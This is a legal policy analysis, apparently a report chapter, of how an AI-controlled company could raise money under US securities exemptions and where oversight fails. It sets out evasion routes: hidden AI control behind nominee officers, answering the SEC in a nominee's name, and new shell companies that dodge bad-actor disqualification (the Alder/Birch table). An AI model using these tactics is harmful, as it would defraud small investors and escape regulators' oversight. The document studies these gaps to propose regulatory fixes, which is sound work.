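Wealthy investors do not always question a company closely before they invest. The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million privately between 2013 and 2015 while exaggerating what its machines could do. An adviser who helped a rich family invest $100 million later testified that she feared losing the opportunity if she pressed too hard. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, eventually went to prison for defrauding investors. An AI-controlled company with an attractive story could benefit from the same reluctance,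 and its investors might have no person in charge to blame if it misled them.

The company with no human officer meets its first clear legal obstacle when it applies for an EDGAR account, and its second when an individual has to sign Form D. Both concern the notice, which can be filed after the first sale. The company could therefore find buyers, take their money and keep its exemption without any human signing for it, although it would break the law on day 27 by failing to file. Opening a bank account to receive the money would be a more immediate problem.

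The company could hire a lawyer to sign the filing, but then a human would be signing for it. If it ignored the deadline, the main federal penalty specific to Form D would be losing the use of Rule 506 for later offerings, and only after a court order. An AI might try to avoid that by forming a new company. But Rule 507 also covers affiliates, which include companies under common control, and its wording does not clearly require the controller to be a person. A court could therefore bar the new company too if somebody showed that the same AI ran both.

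## Crowdfunding and Regulation A offerings

Under Rule 506 the Example company could collect $5 million before anyone had to examine it, but almost all its buyers would have to be wealthy. Two other exemptions let a small company sell to ordinary investors if somebody checks the company before it receives their money. A private website called a funding portal does most of this checking under Regulation Crowdfunding, and the SEC's staff does it under Regulation A.

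### How much the crowd may invest

Congress created the crowdfunding exemption in 2012 so that start-ups could raise small sums online. The first offerings opened in May 2016 under a limit of $1 million in twelve months. The SEC raised the limit to $5 million in March 2021, as SEC economists Huang and Ivanov report in *Analysis of Crowdfunding Under the JOBS Act* (2025).

If an AI forms five companies to raise $5 million through each, the five probably share a single $5 million cap. eCFR's *Regulation Crowdfunding, General Rules and Regulations* adds together the sales of all companies under common control. It defines control as the power to direct a company's management "by contract or otherwise", and does not require a person to hold this power. To enforce the shared cap, someone would still have to notice that the same AI runs the companies.

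An accredited investor may invest any amount. Everyone else has a yearly limit that covers all their crowdfunding investments together:

- If either their income or their net worth is below $124,000, they may invest 5 percent of whichever is larger, or $2,500 if that is more.
- If both are at least $124,000, they may invest 10 percent of whichever is larger, up to $124,000.

A nurse who earns $80,000 and has $30,000 in savings may invest 5 percent of $80,000, or $4,000, a year. If she has already put $3,000 into a brewery this year, she has $1,000 left for the Example company. An engineer who earns $150,000 and has a net worth of $300,000 may invest $30,000. To raise $5 million from people like the nurse, the company would need 1,250 of them to invest their full $4,000.

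Only companies formed under the law of an American state, territory or the District of Columbia can use the crowdfunding exemption. This rule excludes a Cayman Islands LLC but not a pair of American LLCs that own each other. The company must also have a specific business plan, so an AI could not raise the money first and decide later what to do with it.

### Form C

Before the offering starts, the company files *Form C* with the SEC and gives the same information to the portal. The form covers the business, its risks, the planned use of the money and the number of employees. It also names anyone with at least 20 percent of the votes, and lists every director and officer with their work history for the past three years. A nominee like Lu Zhang would have to list her time as a cook, which might lead investors to question why she was running a software company.

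As on Form D, the company must list "persons" who perform a director's or officer's functions, so it need not list an AI. But it must also disclose any material fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading, which probably includes the AI's control of the company.

Form C needs almost the same signatures as a registration statement, from the issuer, its top officers and a majority of its directors "or persons performing similar functions". One human can again provide them all. Under Section 4A(c) of the Securities Act, buyers can sue directors and top officers over a material falsehood, who escape liability only if they prove that they did not know of it and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. A nominee who never asked a question would struggle to prove that reasonable care would not have uncovered the falsehood.

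A first-time issuer seeking more than $1,235,000 needs audited accounts. The auditor can be any independent certified public accountant in good standing and need not belong to a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, so the Example company could choose from more auditors than in a registered offering. The accounts do not meet the requirement if the auditor has reservations about them or declines to give an opinion.

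The company sets a target and must return all the money if it falls short. Almost every company sets a low target and accepts money beyond it. Huang and Ivanov found a median target of about $25,000 and a median maximum of about $800,000. The Example company could set a $25,000 target and a $5 million maximum, then raise $60,000 and keep it. Its investors might have expected to own part of a much larger business.

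### What a funding portal must do

The company must sell through a single online platform, which is a funding portal in about 90 percent of offerings and a broker in the rest. A portal may not recommend investments or hold investors' money. A bank or broker holds the money until the offering succeeds, so an AI cannot spend it as it arrives, which Rule 506 would allow. The portal must publish the company's information for at least 21 days before any sale, and investors can cancel until 48 hours before the offering's deadline.

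A portal must run background and securities enforcement checks on the company and on each officer, director and holder of 20 percent of the votes. It must refuse the company if it has reason to believe that one of them has committed an offence that disqualifies the offering, or that the offering could be fraudulent or raises other concerns about protecting investors. If it learns of such a problem later, it must cancel the offering and have the money returned.

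These duties are stricter than an underwriter's, which come mostly from the threat of lawsuits. A portal must also turn a company away if it reasonably believes it cannot adequately assess the risk of fraud, so a cautious portal might refuse an AI-controlled company that has done nothing wrong. A portal can look up a chief executive's criminal record, but an AI has none, and its past behaviour may be a poor guide if somebody has since replaced the model.

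On most other matters, the portal can rely on what the company tells it unless it has reason for doubt. In the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Regulation Crowdfunding and Intermediary Requirements*, staff advise portals to adjust their reliance to how well they know each issuer and to have policies on when to investigate further. A portal that asks only for names and dates of birth will find nothing wrong with a nominee who has no record.

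The rules also restrict an AI's ability to persuade thousands of people in private. Once the company has filed Form C, its advertisements may state the terms and briefly describe the business, but they must send readers to the portal. Any fuller discussion of the terms takes place on the portal, where the public can read it. Before filing, the company may email any number of people to ask whether they are interested, if it says that it cannot yet accept money. Anyone who answers questions for the company on the portal must disclose the connection. The rules do not require the company to say that software wrote the answers, but claiming that a human did would be risky.

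### How well portals do it

FINRA, which oversees portals and brokers, has found that some portals did not turn issuers away after learning of warning signs of fraud. Others left misleading statements on their websites or were slow to return investors' money.

In November 2016, within months of the crowdfunding market's opening, FINRA expelled a portal called uFundingPortal, which had hosted 16 companies that had not filed the required disclosures. Many of the companies gave the same unsupported valuation of $5 million. An AI could form companies in bulk and write a different, plausible plan for each, so a portal would need to be more alert to catch them.

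*SEC v. Shumake*, filed in September 2021, is closer to the Example company with a nominee officer. The SEC alleged that a man with a criminal conviction secretly helped run two cannabis property companies while other people appeared as their officers. The companies raised about $1.9 million through the portal TruCrowd. According to the SEC, TruCrowd's chief executive ignored warning signs, including the man's involvement and his criminal record. A check on the named officers could miss a hidden human controller as well as a hidden AI, but this man had a record that the portal could find once it knew whom to look up.

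Larger portals have also broken the rules. In 2022 FINRA fined Wefunder $1.4 million and StartEngine $350,000. These two portals hosted nearly half of all crowdfunding offerings that began between 2016 and 2024, according to Huang and Ivanov's figures.

These cases involve portals that regulators caught, so they do not show how many doubtful companies other portals rejected. Portals usually earn a share of what a company raises, so they lose income when they refuse a company, but a well-known portal would also lose business if its offerings kept turning out to be frauds. A portal close to failure has less business to lose, and 48 of the 131 portals that had ever registered had withdrawn by the end of 2024.

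At that point 83 portals remained. The rules do not require a portal that rejects a company to warn the others, so the Example company could apply to another one. The formation agents in the *Global Shell Games* experiment had the same weakness, since a customer who kept asking would eventually find a careless agent.

### Regulation A

Regulation A dates from 1936, but few companies used it until the SEC rewrote it in 2015. SEC staff cleared only 26 offerings from 2012 to 2014 (Huang 2025, *Analysis of the Regulation A Market*).

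The exemption now has two tiers. Under Tier 1 a company may raise up to $20 million in twelve months without an audit, but it must also satisfy regulators in each state where it sells. Some states, unlike the SEC, can reject an offering they consider unfair to investors. Under Tier 2 the limit is $75 million and states cannot require registration, but the company needs audited accounts and must report to the SEC twice a year. An unaccredited individual can usually put up to 10 percent of their income or net worth, whichever is larger, into a Tier 2 offering. The nurse could therefore invest $8,000, twice her crowdfunding limit.

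A Regulation A issuer must be a company formed in the United States or Canada with its principal place of business in either country. SEC staff read "principal place of business" as the place from which the company's officers, partners or managers mainly direct its activities. This test is easy to apply when an informed officer works in Ohio, but less clear when the company is run by an AI on rented servers in several countries. A company with no human officer would have nobody whose location could determine its principal place of business.

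The company files an offering statement on the SEC's *Form 1-A*, which contains basic data about the issuer, an offering circular for investors, and exhibits such as contracts and a legal opinion. It must be signed by the same people who would sign a registration statement, except that if the company has no board, a majority of another "governing body" can sign, according to the SEC's *New Forms Included in Final Rule*. If one person signs for another, the company must normally file evidence of the signer's authority.

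SEC staff then review the statement and send comments, much as they do in a registered offering. The company cannot sell until the SEC declares the statement "qualified". A registration statement, by contrast, can take effect automatically after 20 days. Some registered issuers used that rule to go ahead without the staff during the 2025 government shutdown, but a Regulation A issuer could not have done so. An AI that wanted to avoid further questions would therefore do better to register, at least in this respect.

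In the first 16 months under the new rules, offerings took a median of 78 days to qualify after the first public filing, according to an SEC study reported by Crowdfund Insider (2016). Tier 2 offerings took longer, averaging 121 days. Legal work cost about $50,000 on average and the audit about $15,000. These figures are ten years old, and SEC staff and lawyers have handled many more offerings since.

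Huang counted 1,426 qualified offerings between June 2015 and the end of 2024, excluding another 445 that issuers had withdrawn or abandoned.

Officers face less personal risk than in a registered offering because Section 11 and the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications do not apply. Buyers can still sue a seller over a false offering circular under Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, and the seller must prove that it took reasonable care.

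### Blockstack's token offering

In 2019 Blockstack, a New York company building a network for decentralised apps, became the first to get SEC approval to sell a crypto token under Regulation A. It had raised about $50 million in 2017, mainly from accredited investors, and wanted to sell its Stacks tokens to ordinary people.

Blockstack filed its offering statement publicly on 11 April 2019, and the SEC qualified it 90 days later, on 10 July. The company's co-founder, Muneeb Ali, said the whole process, including the work before the public filing, had taken about ten months and cost about $2 million. Lawyers and accountants had to work out how rules for shares applied to a token, which nobody had done before under Regulation A.

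The sale ended in September 2019. Blockstack announced that it had raised $23 million from more than 4,500 buyers, but only about $15.5 million came from the Regulation A offering. Most of the rest came from a separate sale to investors outside the United States. Approval therefore cost about 13 cents for every dollar the Regulation A offering raised. The same total cost would use up two-fifths of the Example company's $5 million.

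Ordinary shares in a bookkeeping company would raise fewer legal problems than Blockstack's tokens, but the first issuer to tell SEC staff that an AI makes its decisions should also expect questions that nobody has answered. The staff might ask who can overrule the AI, what happens if its developer withdraws the model, and how investors would learn that somebody had changed its instructions. Blockstack had human founders who could explain its plans and enough money from its earlier sale to wait ten months.

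### Typical raises

Regulation A issuers reported raising about $9.4 billion by the end of 2024, with a median of $2.3 million per issuer. Crowdfunding issuers reported raising about $1.3 billion, and the median successful offering raised $113,000. The Example company's $5 million is about twice the median for Regulation A and 44 times the median for crowdfunding.

Estimates of the success rate for crowdfunding offerings vary. In the SEC's count, Huang and Ivanov found reported proceeds for 3,869 of 8,492 offerings, or 46 percent. That count is probably too low because some companies that raised money never filed the report on which it relies. Crowdfund Insider's *Regulation Crowdfunding (Reg CF) Turns 10* (2026) gives 7,459 successes out of 10,771 offerings, or 69 percent, over the market's first ten years.

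Crowdfund Insider also found that only about half of the 6,063 successful issuers had since filed annual reports or raised more money. Some were too new to have a report due, and the rules allow others to stop reporting. But a company that fails to file a required annual report keeps the exemption for the shares it has already sold. It cannot use crowdfunding again until it catches up on its filings, but that would do little to deter an AI that never planned a second offering.

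The Example company would not stand out for having few staff. The median company in a qualified Regulation A offering had one employee, and the median was zero among offerings by issuers that reported raising at least $1 million. Many of these issuers are vehicles that a common sponsor sets up (one sponsor set up 292), so the people who manage them work for another company. SEC staff are used to issuers with no employees, and would need some other reason to ask whether any people were involved.

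### Time and scrutiny per dollar

On each form, the SEC prints an estimate of how many hours the form takes to complete. The table uses those estimates, on the assumption that the company chooses Tier 2 of Regulation A.

| | Crowdfunding | Regulation A, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks before any sale | Auditor and portal | Auditor and SEC staff |
| Wait before the first sale | At least 21 days after the portal publishes the offering | Median of 78 days after public filing (both tiers, 2015–16) |
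| Paperwork | 69 hours | 717 hours |
| Hours per $1 million, if the company raises $5 million | 14 | 143 |
| Hours per $1 million, at the yearly cap | 14 | 10 |
| Hours per $1 million, at the median raise | 614 | 299 |

Raising $5 million through crowdfunding takes about a tenth of the paperwork of a Regulation A offering. Regulation A takes less paperwork per dollar only if the company raises more than about $52 million. The estimate for Form C, the crowdfunding form, may be somewhat low for a first filing, because companies also use the form for short progress updates.

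An AI can draft documents quickly and cheaply, so the extra 648 hours would deter it much less than they would deter a human founder. Waiting would be a bigger problem if the AI needed computing power soon. The law sets a shorter minimum offering period for crowdfunding, but successful offerings had a median length of 3.3 months. A Regulation A company would still have to find buyers after qualification, so crowdfunding would probably be faster if enough people wanted the shares.

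Scrutiny per dollar raised is harder to measure. A portal may spend an afternoon on a company that wants $100,000 and not much longer on one that wants $5 million. SEC staff read the whole offering statement and can keep asking questions for months, but they work mainly from documents. A portal can ask to meet the chief executive, which is a better way to expose a nominee than reading documents, but the rules do not require a meeting.

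### The Example company on both routes

The company with an informed officer could lawfully use either exemption. It might find Regulation A more dependable, because SEC staff review disclosure and cannot reject an offering just because an AI runs the business. A crowdfunding portal that is told about the AI has to decide whether it can assess the risk of fraud. The officer could help by giving the portal read-only access to the bank account and showing that the AI cannot make large payments without approval.

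The company with a nominee officer can get onto a careless portal more easily than the honest company can get onto a careful one. The nominee has no criminal record, can sign on every signature line of Form C and can copy the AI's answers into the portal's discussion page. Under Regulation A, the AI could answer the SEC staff's comment letters in the nominee's name. The auditor may be the only outsider who questions the nominee at length. If the deception came out later, 1,250 small investors would each have lost a few thousand dollars, too little for most of them to justify hiring a lawyer on their own.

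A company with no human officer cannot properly complete Form C or Form 1-A, because it has no principal executive officer to sign. Unlike under Rule 506, this is a problem before the sale, because a crowdfunding company has no exemption until it files Form C, and a Regulation A company cannot sell until the SEC qualifies its offering. The AI could invent an officer, but the crowdfunding portal's background check might find no trace of that person. A stolen identity would be harder to detect.

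### Possible changes in 2026

The SEC told the March 2026 small business forum that it would consider the suggested $20 million crowdfunding cap when it looked at updating the exempt offering rules, including Regulation Crowdfunding and Regulation A.

Some speakers at the forum thought crowdfunding carried a stigma, which may explain why stronger companies look elsewhere for money. A higher cap could attract them, but it would also let an AI-controlled company raise four times as much after passing the same background check. If the SEC raises the cap, it should consider requiring portals to meet the chief executive of any company that wants more than $5 million.

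## Bad actor disqualification

Bad actor disqualification prevents a company from using Regulation Crowdfunding, Regulation A or Rule 506 if it, or anyone on a list of connected people and firms, has a relevant conviction, order or bar. A crowdfunding portal therefore checks the records of a company's officers. The disqualification appears in Rule 503 for crowdfunding, Rule 262 for Regulation A and Rule 506(d) for private placements. Mondaq's *Bad Actor Disqualification Provisions of Regulation A, Regulation CF and Regulation D* describes the three versions as substantially the same. Rule 504 uses the private placement version, and the SEC's 2026 crypto proposal would apply much the same list.

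Rule 506 had no bad actor disqualification before 23 September 2013. State disqualification rules did not apply to Rule 506 offerings either, according to the Federal Register's *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" from Rule 506 Offerings* (2013). Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed after the 2008 financial crisis, to make the SEC add a disqualification to the rule.

A disqualified company that sells anyway, with no other exemption, has made an unregistered sale, and its buyers can sue for their money back.

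### Whose record counts

The people and firms whose records matter are called covered persons. The text of Rule 262 in the eCFR's *Disqualification provisions* lists:

- the issuer, its predecessors and any affiliated issuer
- the issuer's directors, executive officers, general partners and managing members, and any other officer who takes part in the offering
- anyone who holds at least 20 percent of the votes
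- any promoter connected with the issuer "in any capacity" when it files or sells
- anyone who receives payment for finding investors, along with that firm's own directors, officers and managing members

Rule 506(d) adds the investment managers of funds.

Some of these categories depend on what a person does, whatever their title. Executive officers include anyone who makes policy for the company as a president or senior vice president would, according to the SEC staff's guide for small companies, *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" from Rule 506 Offerings* (2013). SEC staff answers (2021) explain that someone can also hold votes through an informal understanding with the registered shareholder. A human who secretly ran a company through nominees would therefore probably be a covered person.

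The disqualification rule does not cover investors with non-voting shares as owners. If the Example company sold only non-voting shares, it would not have to check whether its buyers had criminal records.

### Which offences count

The table shows the disqualifying events and how long each one matters.

| Event | How long it disqualifies |
|---|---|
| Criminal conviction connected with a securities sale, a false SEC filing or the business of a broker, adviser or similar firm | 10 years, or 5 for the issuer, its predecessors and affiliated issuers |
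| Court injunction about the same subjects | 5 years, if still in force |
| Bar by a state financial regulator or certain federal ones | While the bar lasts |
| Final order by one of those regulators for fraudulent or deceptive conduct | 10 years |
| SEC order that suspends or restricts a broker or adviser, or bars someone from the industry | While the restriction lasts |
| SEC order to stop committing fraud that requires scienter (intent or recklessness), or to stop violating Section 5 | 5 years, if still in force |
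| SEC stop order or suspension of a Regulation A offering | 5 years, and while a case is pending |
| Suspension or expulsion by an exchange or FINRA | While it lasts |
| Postal Service order over false representations | 5 years |

The look-back period runs from the date of the conviction or order, even if the misconduct happened much earlier. An SEC fine alone does not disqualify the person fined. Foreign convictions do not count under Rule 506(d), so Lu Zhang's 74 convictions in New Zealand would not have prevented her from directing an American company that raised money under Rule 506. Her offense, giving a false address to a company registrar, is also not on the rule's list of disqualifying offenses.

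A company can also lose these exemptions before anyone decides it did something wrong. American CryptoFed probably could not have used Rule 506 or Regulation A from November 2022 to February 2026, while its stop order case was pending.

If a court convicts a director halfway through a Rule 506 offering, the earlier sales keep their exemption. The company cannot make further sales under the rule until the director leaves or the SEC grants a waiver. Events before 23 September 2013 do not disqualify a Rule 506 offering, but the company must tell investors in writing about any that would otherwise do so, such as a lifetime bar from 2012.

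### Reasonable care

Outside crowdfunding, the company mostly investigates its own people. It keeps the exemption if it can prove that it did not know about a disqualification and could not have found out with reasonable care, which requires some factual inquiry. The company can use questionnaires, and SEC staff let it rely on a covered person's promise to report any later conviction or order. In a long offering, the company has to repeat its checks from time to time, for instance by searching public databases again.

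The defence also protects a company that could not have discovered that somebody was a covered person. A company might keep the exemption if its honest chief executive did not know that a convicted fraudster controlled its largest shareholder.

An AI could do these checks very well, for example by searching court records and regulators' databases for every officer each morning. The defence would be less likely to excuse the AI's own past. If the AI had kept records of an earlier company that the SEC had sanctioned, its new company would struggle to claim ignorance. A fresh copy of the AI might have no such records, but a court would still ask what a reasonable inquiry would have found. A company that had deliberately deleted the evidence should not be able to rely on the defence.

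### Waivers

The SEC may waive a disqualification for good cause, and it lets the director of its Division of Corporation Finance make most of these decisions. The company does not need a waiver if the court or regulator behind the original order states in writing that the order should not disqualify anyone.

When deciding whether to grant a waiver, SEC staff consider who was responsible for the misconduct, how long it lasted, what the applicant has done to prevent a repeat, and how much harm denying the waiver would cause. According to the SEC's *Waivers of Disqualification under Regulation A and Rules 505 and 506* (2017), it counts against an applicant if the responsible officer or controller still has influence over the applicant. Removing that person generally helps. An applicant with a criminal conviction or a scienter-based violation in a securities sale has a much heavier burden.

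An AI-controlled company could offer to replace its AI. SEC staff can easily confirm that a chief executive has left, but they would need technical tests to tell whether a new model was less likely to mislead investors. Keeping the same model and changing only its instructions would be more like retraining a chief executive than replacing one.

Few figures are available on how often waivers succeed. In March 2015, SEC chair Mary Jo White said the agency had approved only about half of requests for two types of waiver over the previous year and a half, according to an *American Banker* opinion piece by Knight. That is too little to estimate the current rate, especially as the process has changed several times.

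Before companies agree to settle with the SEC, they want to know whether they will get a waiver. *SEC's Reboot on Waiver Requests in Enforcement Settlements* (Anello and Albert, 2019) reports that Chairman Jay Clayton changed how the agency handled waiver requests in 2019. In September 2025 the SEC said it would again let companies ask it to consider a settlement and a waiver together.

*Improving the Waiver Process and Rules Governing Certain Disqualifications* (2025), a letter from SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, proposes that some waivers take effect unless the SEC objects within ten business days. A company could use this faster process if its case involved no industry bar, loss of registration, finding of scienter-based fraud or American felony conviction.

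SIFMA's proposal would especially benefit an AI-controlled company. If an AI writes a false statement without the human officer's knowledge, the SEC may be unable to prove that anyone intended to deceive. It might settle for a lesser violation, and the company would then qualify for the faster waiver because no human was in control. If the SEC adopts something like this proposal, it should exclude cases in which an AI made the misleading statements.

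### Does disqualification reduce fraud?

Disqualification is expensive for companies that raise money often. In a 2015 study, the law professor Urska Velikonja describes the exemptions that a disqualified company loses as among "the most cost-effective options for raising external capital" (quoted in Choe and Statucki, *What Remedies Under New Admin's SEC Could Look Like*). SIFMA says losing them can matter more to a company than the penalty. Established firms therefore have a good reason to avoid the offences that trigger disqualification, but that does not show how much fraud the rule prevents.

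Knight objects that Velikonja's study of when the SEC grants waivers lacked data on how many companies had applied, so big companies might have received a large share only because they applied more often. He also argues that there is no proof that waivers encourage further misconduct, even though some companies received them several years in a row.

No published study appears to have measured the bad actor rule's effect on fraud. Comparing Rule 506 offerings before and after September 2013, when the rule came into force, would not isolate its effect, because the SEC began allowing public advertising under Rule 506(c) on the same day. Velikonja (2019) assembled a database of more than 15,000 defendants in SEC cases, which would be a useful start for a study of repeat offenders.

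### A controller with no legal past

The rule works best against a person who cheats investors, is convicted or barred, and then tries to raise money again. That person keeps the same name and record at the next company. An AI has no comparable record, because a court cannot convict it and FINRA cannot expel it. It can also form a new company with no record and choose a nominee whose record is clean.

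An AI that sets prices and approves spending does the work of an executive officer, but the definition of that term, like the one on Form D, covers only persons. To disqualify the new company, the SEC would have to find a human or legal person who has a disqualifying record and fits one of the categories.

"Promoter" is the most promising category. It covers any individual or legal entity that directly or indirectly takes the initiative in founding the business, or that receives, in connection with the founding, at least 10 percent of a class of the issuer's securities or of the proceeds from selling a class, with exceptions for some ordinary payments. A sanctioned company could therefore be the promoter of a new one if it paid for the formation or supplied the plan. projectfinance.law's *Demystifying How the New Rule 506 "Bad Actor" Disqualification Impacts Private Funds* reads the rule's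 phrase "in any capacity" broadly enough to include a promoter who is now only a consultant. The category does not cover the old company if it played no part in the founding, or if it no longer has any connection with the new company when the new company sells shares.

The SEC's staff read "affiliated issuer" in Rule 506(d) to mean only an affiliate that is selling securities in the same offering. An older company that is selling nothing is outside that definition, even if the same AI controls both it and the company raising money. The staff could adopt a broader reading that covers both companies. Rule 262 has a provision about companies under the common control of a "third party", a phrase that does not obviously exclude an AI. But large corporate groups would object that, under a broader reading, one subsidiary's offence could disqualify all the others.

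The AI's developer is a legal person and might have a record. A developer that built the system to launch companies and took a share of each one would look very much like a promoter. One that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers does not look like a promoter, because it takes no initiative in founding their businesses. Treating it as one would also mean that a single order against the developer could disqualify thousands of honest companies. A developer that does count as a promoter affects the new company's exemption only if the developer itself, and not just the AI's previous company, has a listed conviction, order or bar.

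### Starting again with a second company

Suppose an AI runs Alder, a bookkeeping company with a nominee chief executive. The AI advertises Alder's shares to the public without registering them or meeting the conditions of an exemption, and sells $2 million worth. On 1 June 2027 the SEC orders Alder and the nominee to stop violating Section 5. Unless the order ends early or the SEC grants a waiver, neither Alder nor any other company the nominee directs can use Rule 506, Regulation A or crowdfunding until June 2032.

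A week later the AI forms Birch, hires a different nominee with no record, and prepares to sell $5 million of non-voting shares under Rule 506(c). The table shows what would disqualify Birch and how the AI could avoid disqualification.

| Category | What would disqualify Birch | How the AI could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Birch takes over Alder's business | Start a new business |
| Affiliated issuer | Alder sells securities in the same offering | Have Alder sell nothing |
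| Director or executive officer | Alder's nominee takes a post at Birch | Hire somebody else |
| 20 percent owner | Alder holds Birch's voting shares | Give them to someone with no record |
| Promoter | Alder pays to set up Birch and stays connected with it | Pay with money from elsewhere and cut the connection |

Most of these steps cost little, but giving up Alder's business would be expensive if it earns as much as the Example company's $600,000 a year. The rule could therefore put real pressure on an AI that wants to keep a profitable company, but it would have much less effect on one that only wants investors' money and can invent a new business plan in minutes.

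A bank record showing that Alder paid Birch's formation agent would also support an argument that Alder was a promoter of Birch. If a human founder set up both companies, the founder would be a promoter of Birch, but that would disqualify Birch only if the founder personally had a disqualifying record. The SEC should therefore look for the founder during its case against Alder and, if the evidence supports it, name the founder in the order.

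If the AI falls into none of the categories, Birch can truthfully certify on Form D that it is not disqualified, and its investors might never hear of Alder. Leaving Alder out could still be fraud if Birch boasted about the AI's business record. An officer who knew the history would be wise to disclose it, but a nominee might not know it.

Without a human officer, whether Birch is disqualified depends on its structure. If it were one of two LLCs that own and manage each other, each would be a covered person for the other, so an order against one would disqualify both, though the AI could abandon that pair and form another.

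When deciding whether a company is disqualified, the SEC could count the record of any other company that the same AI had controlled, but it would first have to define "the same AI". Arbel and colleagues describe this as a problem of "thick" identity, since one copy of a model might run an honest company while another copy runs a fraudulent one.

A more practical rule would require the issuer to name whoever pays for the AI and can switch it off, and would treat them as a covered person. That would usually identify a human or an established company. But if Birch paid for its own computing and nobody else could switch the AI off, the issuer could name only Birch.

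## Offshore offerings under Regulation S

The SEC's order would bar Alder from using Rule 506, Regulation A or the crowdfunding exemption until 2032, but Alder could start selling shares to people in Britain under Regulation S the day after the order. The SEC adopted Regulation S in 1990 for sales outside the United States. It has no bad actor disqualification, no cap on the amount raised, no form to file and no wealth requirement for buyers.

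Regulation S excludes offers and sales made abroad only from Section 5's registration requirement. According to the introductory notes in the SEC's *Regulation S* (2012), the fraud ban still applies, and a company loses the exclusion if it uses offshore sales as part of a scheme to evade registration, even if it follows every rule in the regulation.

### When a sale counts as offshore

The company may not make the offer to anyone in the United States. The buyer must also be abroad when placing the order, or the company must reasonably believe that the buyer is abroad. A court that treats an AI-controlled company as knowing what is in its records would presumably also let the company form a belief from those records.

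Regulation S also prohibits "directed selling efforts", meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to prepare the American market for the securities. eCFR's *§ 230.902 Definitions* includes the example of advertising the offering in a magazine with a US circulation of at least 15,000 copies an issue.

During any waiting period, the company must also avoid selling to a "U.S. person". For individuals, this means anyone who resides in the United States, whatever their citizenship, so an American who lives in Lisbon is not a U.S. person. A company still cannot aim an offering at groups of Americans abroad, such as soldiers on a foreign base.

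### Three categories and their waiting periods

Regulation S bases the length of its waiting period on how likely the securities are to reach the American market. Without a waiting period, a company could sell shares to a friendly buyer overseas who resold them to Americans the same week.

| Category | Main securities covered | Wait before sales to U.S. persons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Securities of foreign issuers with little American trading in them; some offerings directed at a single foreign country | None |
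| 2 | Shares of foreign companies that report to the SEC; debt of any reporting company or of a foreign company that does not report | 40 days |
| 3 | Everything else, including most shares of American companies | 40 days for debt; one year for shares, or six months if the company reports to the SEC |

The SEC is strictest about American companies' shares because issuers had abused Regulation S. In 1998 it extended the restricted period for those shares to one year, after first proposing two (Federal Register, 1998). Buyers must certify that they are not U.S. persons and agree to the resale limits, and the company must refuse to register a transfer that breaks them. Even after a year, a buyer needs registration or an exemption to resell the shares in the United States.

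A company formed abroad can often avoid these conditions. Under the SEC's long-standing test, it counts as foreign unless American residents hold most of its votes and it has another strong link to the United States, such as having most of its assets there or a majority of American directors or executive officers. If an AI-controlled Cayman Islands company sold only non-voting shares and another Cayman company held its voting shares, it could count as foreign even if its servers were in Virginia.

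The Example company could not shorten the wait by selling its shares first and moving abroad later. SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC fixes the category at the time of the offering, so a later change in the issuer's circumstances does not affect securities it has already sold.

### Keeping American buyers out

Anyone in the United States can open a foreign company's website, so the SEC had to decide when a web page counts as an offer in the United States. Under the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998), this depends on whether the issuer has targeted the United States. A foreign issuer generally has not done so if its site prominently states that the offer is only for other countries and the issuer takes reasonable steps to avoid selling to U.S. persons, such as asking for a postal address or telephone number before each sale.

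American issuers must also require visitors to show that they are not U.S. persons before giving them a password for the offering documents. The SEC reasoned that an American company's securities are likely to end up in American markets and that investors expect American law to cover them.

Some Americans will lie about where they live to buy into an offshore offering. The SEC does not hold that against an issuer with adequate procedures, but the issuer has to check further if there are warning signs, such as a payment from an American bank or a Social Security number. An AI could compare every payment with the buyer's stated address, so it would have little excuse for missing such a sign.

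The guidance treats email differently from a website because the sender chooses who receives it. An AI that plans to email thousands of people an invitation to invest must therefore first find out which of them are in the United States.

Insights (2025), a securities law journal, still presents the 1998 guidance as the working standard, although token sellers now use tools that were rare then. These include declarations that buyers click to accept, checks of identity documents, and geofencing, which blocks website visitors whose IP addresses appear to be American.

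Geofencing is quick and cheap, but an internet address only suggests where a buyer is connecting from, while U.S. person status depends on where the buyer lives. A Chicago resident on holiday in Spain would get past the block and still be a U.S. person. A declaration addresses residence directly but relies on the buyer's honesty. Proof of address is better evidence, and the company can keep a copy in case a regulator asks for it.

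### Block.one and the EOS sale

The largest test of such measures involved a company run by people. Block.one, a Cayman Islands company with offices in Hong Kong and Virginia, sold tokens from 26 June 2017 to 1 June 2018 to pay for blockchain software called EOSIO. Buyers could later exchange the tokens for EOS, the currency of a new blockchain.

A smart contract ran the sale. It distributed 200 million tokens in the first five days and then auctioned 2 million more every 23 hours, 350 times. Block.one collected about 7.12 million ether (another cryptocurrency), worth $4.1 billion, according to Judge Kaplan's opinion in *Williams v. Block One* (2022). When the sale closed, about 330,000 digital wallets held the tokens, but 100 of those wallets held three-quarters of all the tokens.

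Block.one tried to exclude Americans. It blocked American internet addresses from the page where it sold the tokens, and its purchase agreement prohibited U.S. persons from buying and declared any such purchase void. But in its order, the SEC (2019) found that the company never established whether its buyers were American, and that a number of them were.

Block.one's marketing also undermined its blocks on US buyers. A month before the sale, while promoting itself at a New York conference, it advertised its software on a billboard in Times Square. The SEC described this and similar promotion as directed selling efforts. Block.one also did nothing to stop buyers from reselling to Americans, who could buy the tokens on trading platforms within a week of the sale's start.

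On 30 September 2019 Block.one agreed to pay a $24 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings that the tokens were investment contracts and that Block.one should have registered them. The SEC's order did not require Block.one to refund buyers or register anything. The same day, the SEC waived the disqualification that the order would otherwise have triggered, so Block.one could still use Rule 506 and Regulation A.

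The penalty was about 0.6 percent of what Block.one raised. Blockstack, which followed the rules in the same year, spent about 13 percent of its Regulation A proceeds on getting approval. These figures leave out Block.one's legal fees and the risk of a much harsher outcome, but an AI that compared only the two percentages would conclude that selling first and settling later was cheaper. The law firm Farrell Fritz, in *What to Make of the SEC’s Leniency in the Block.one ICO Settlement?*, suggests that Block.one's blocks on American buyers may explain the light penalty.

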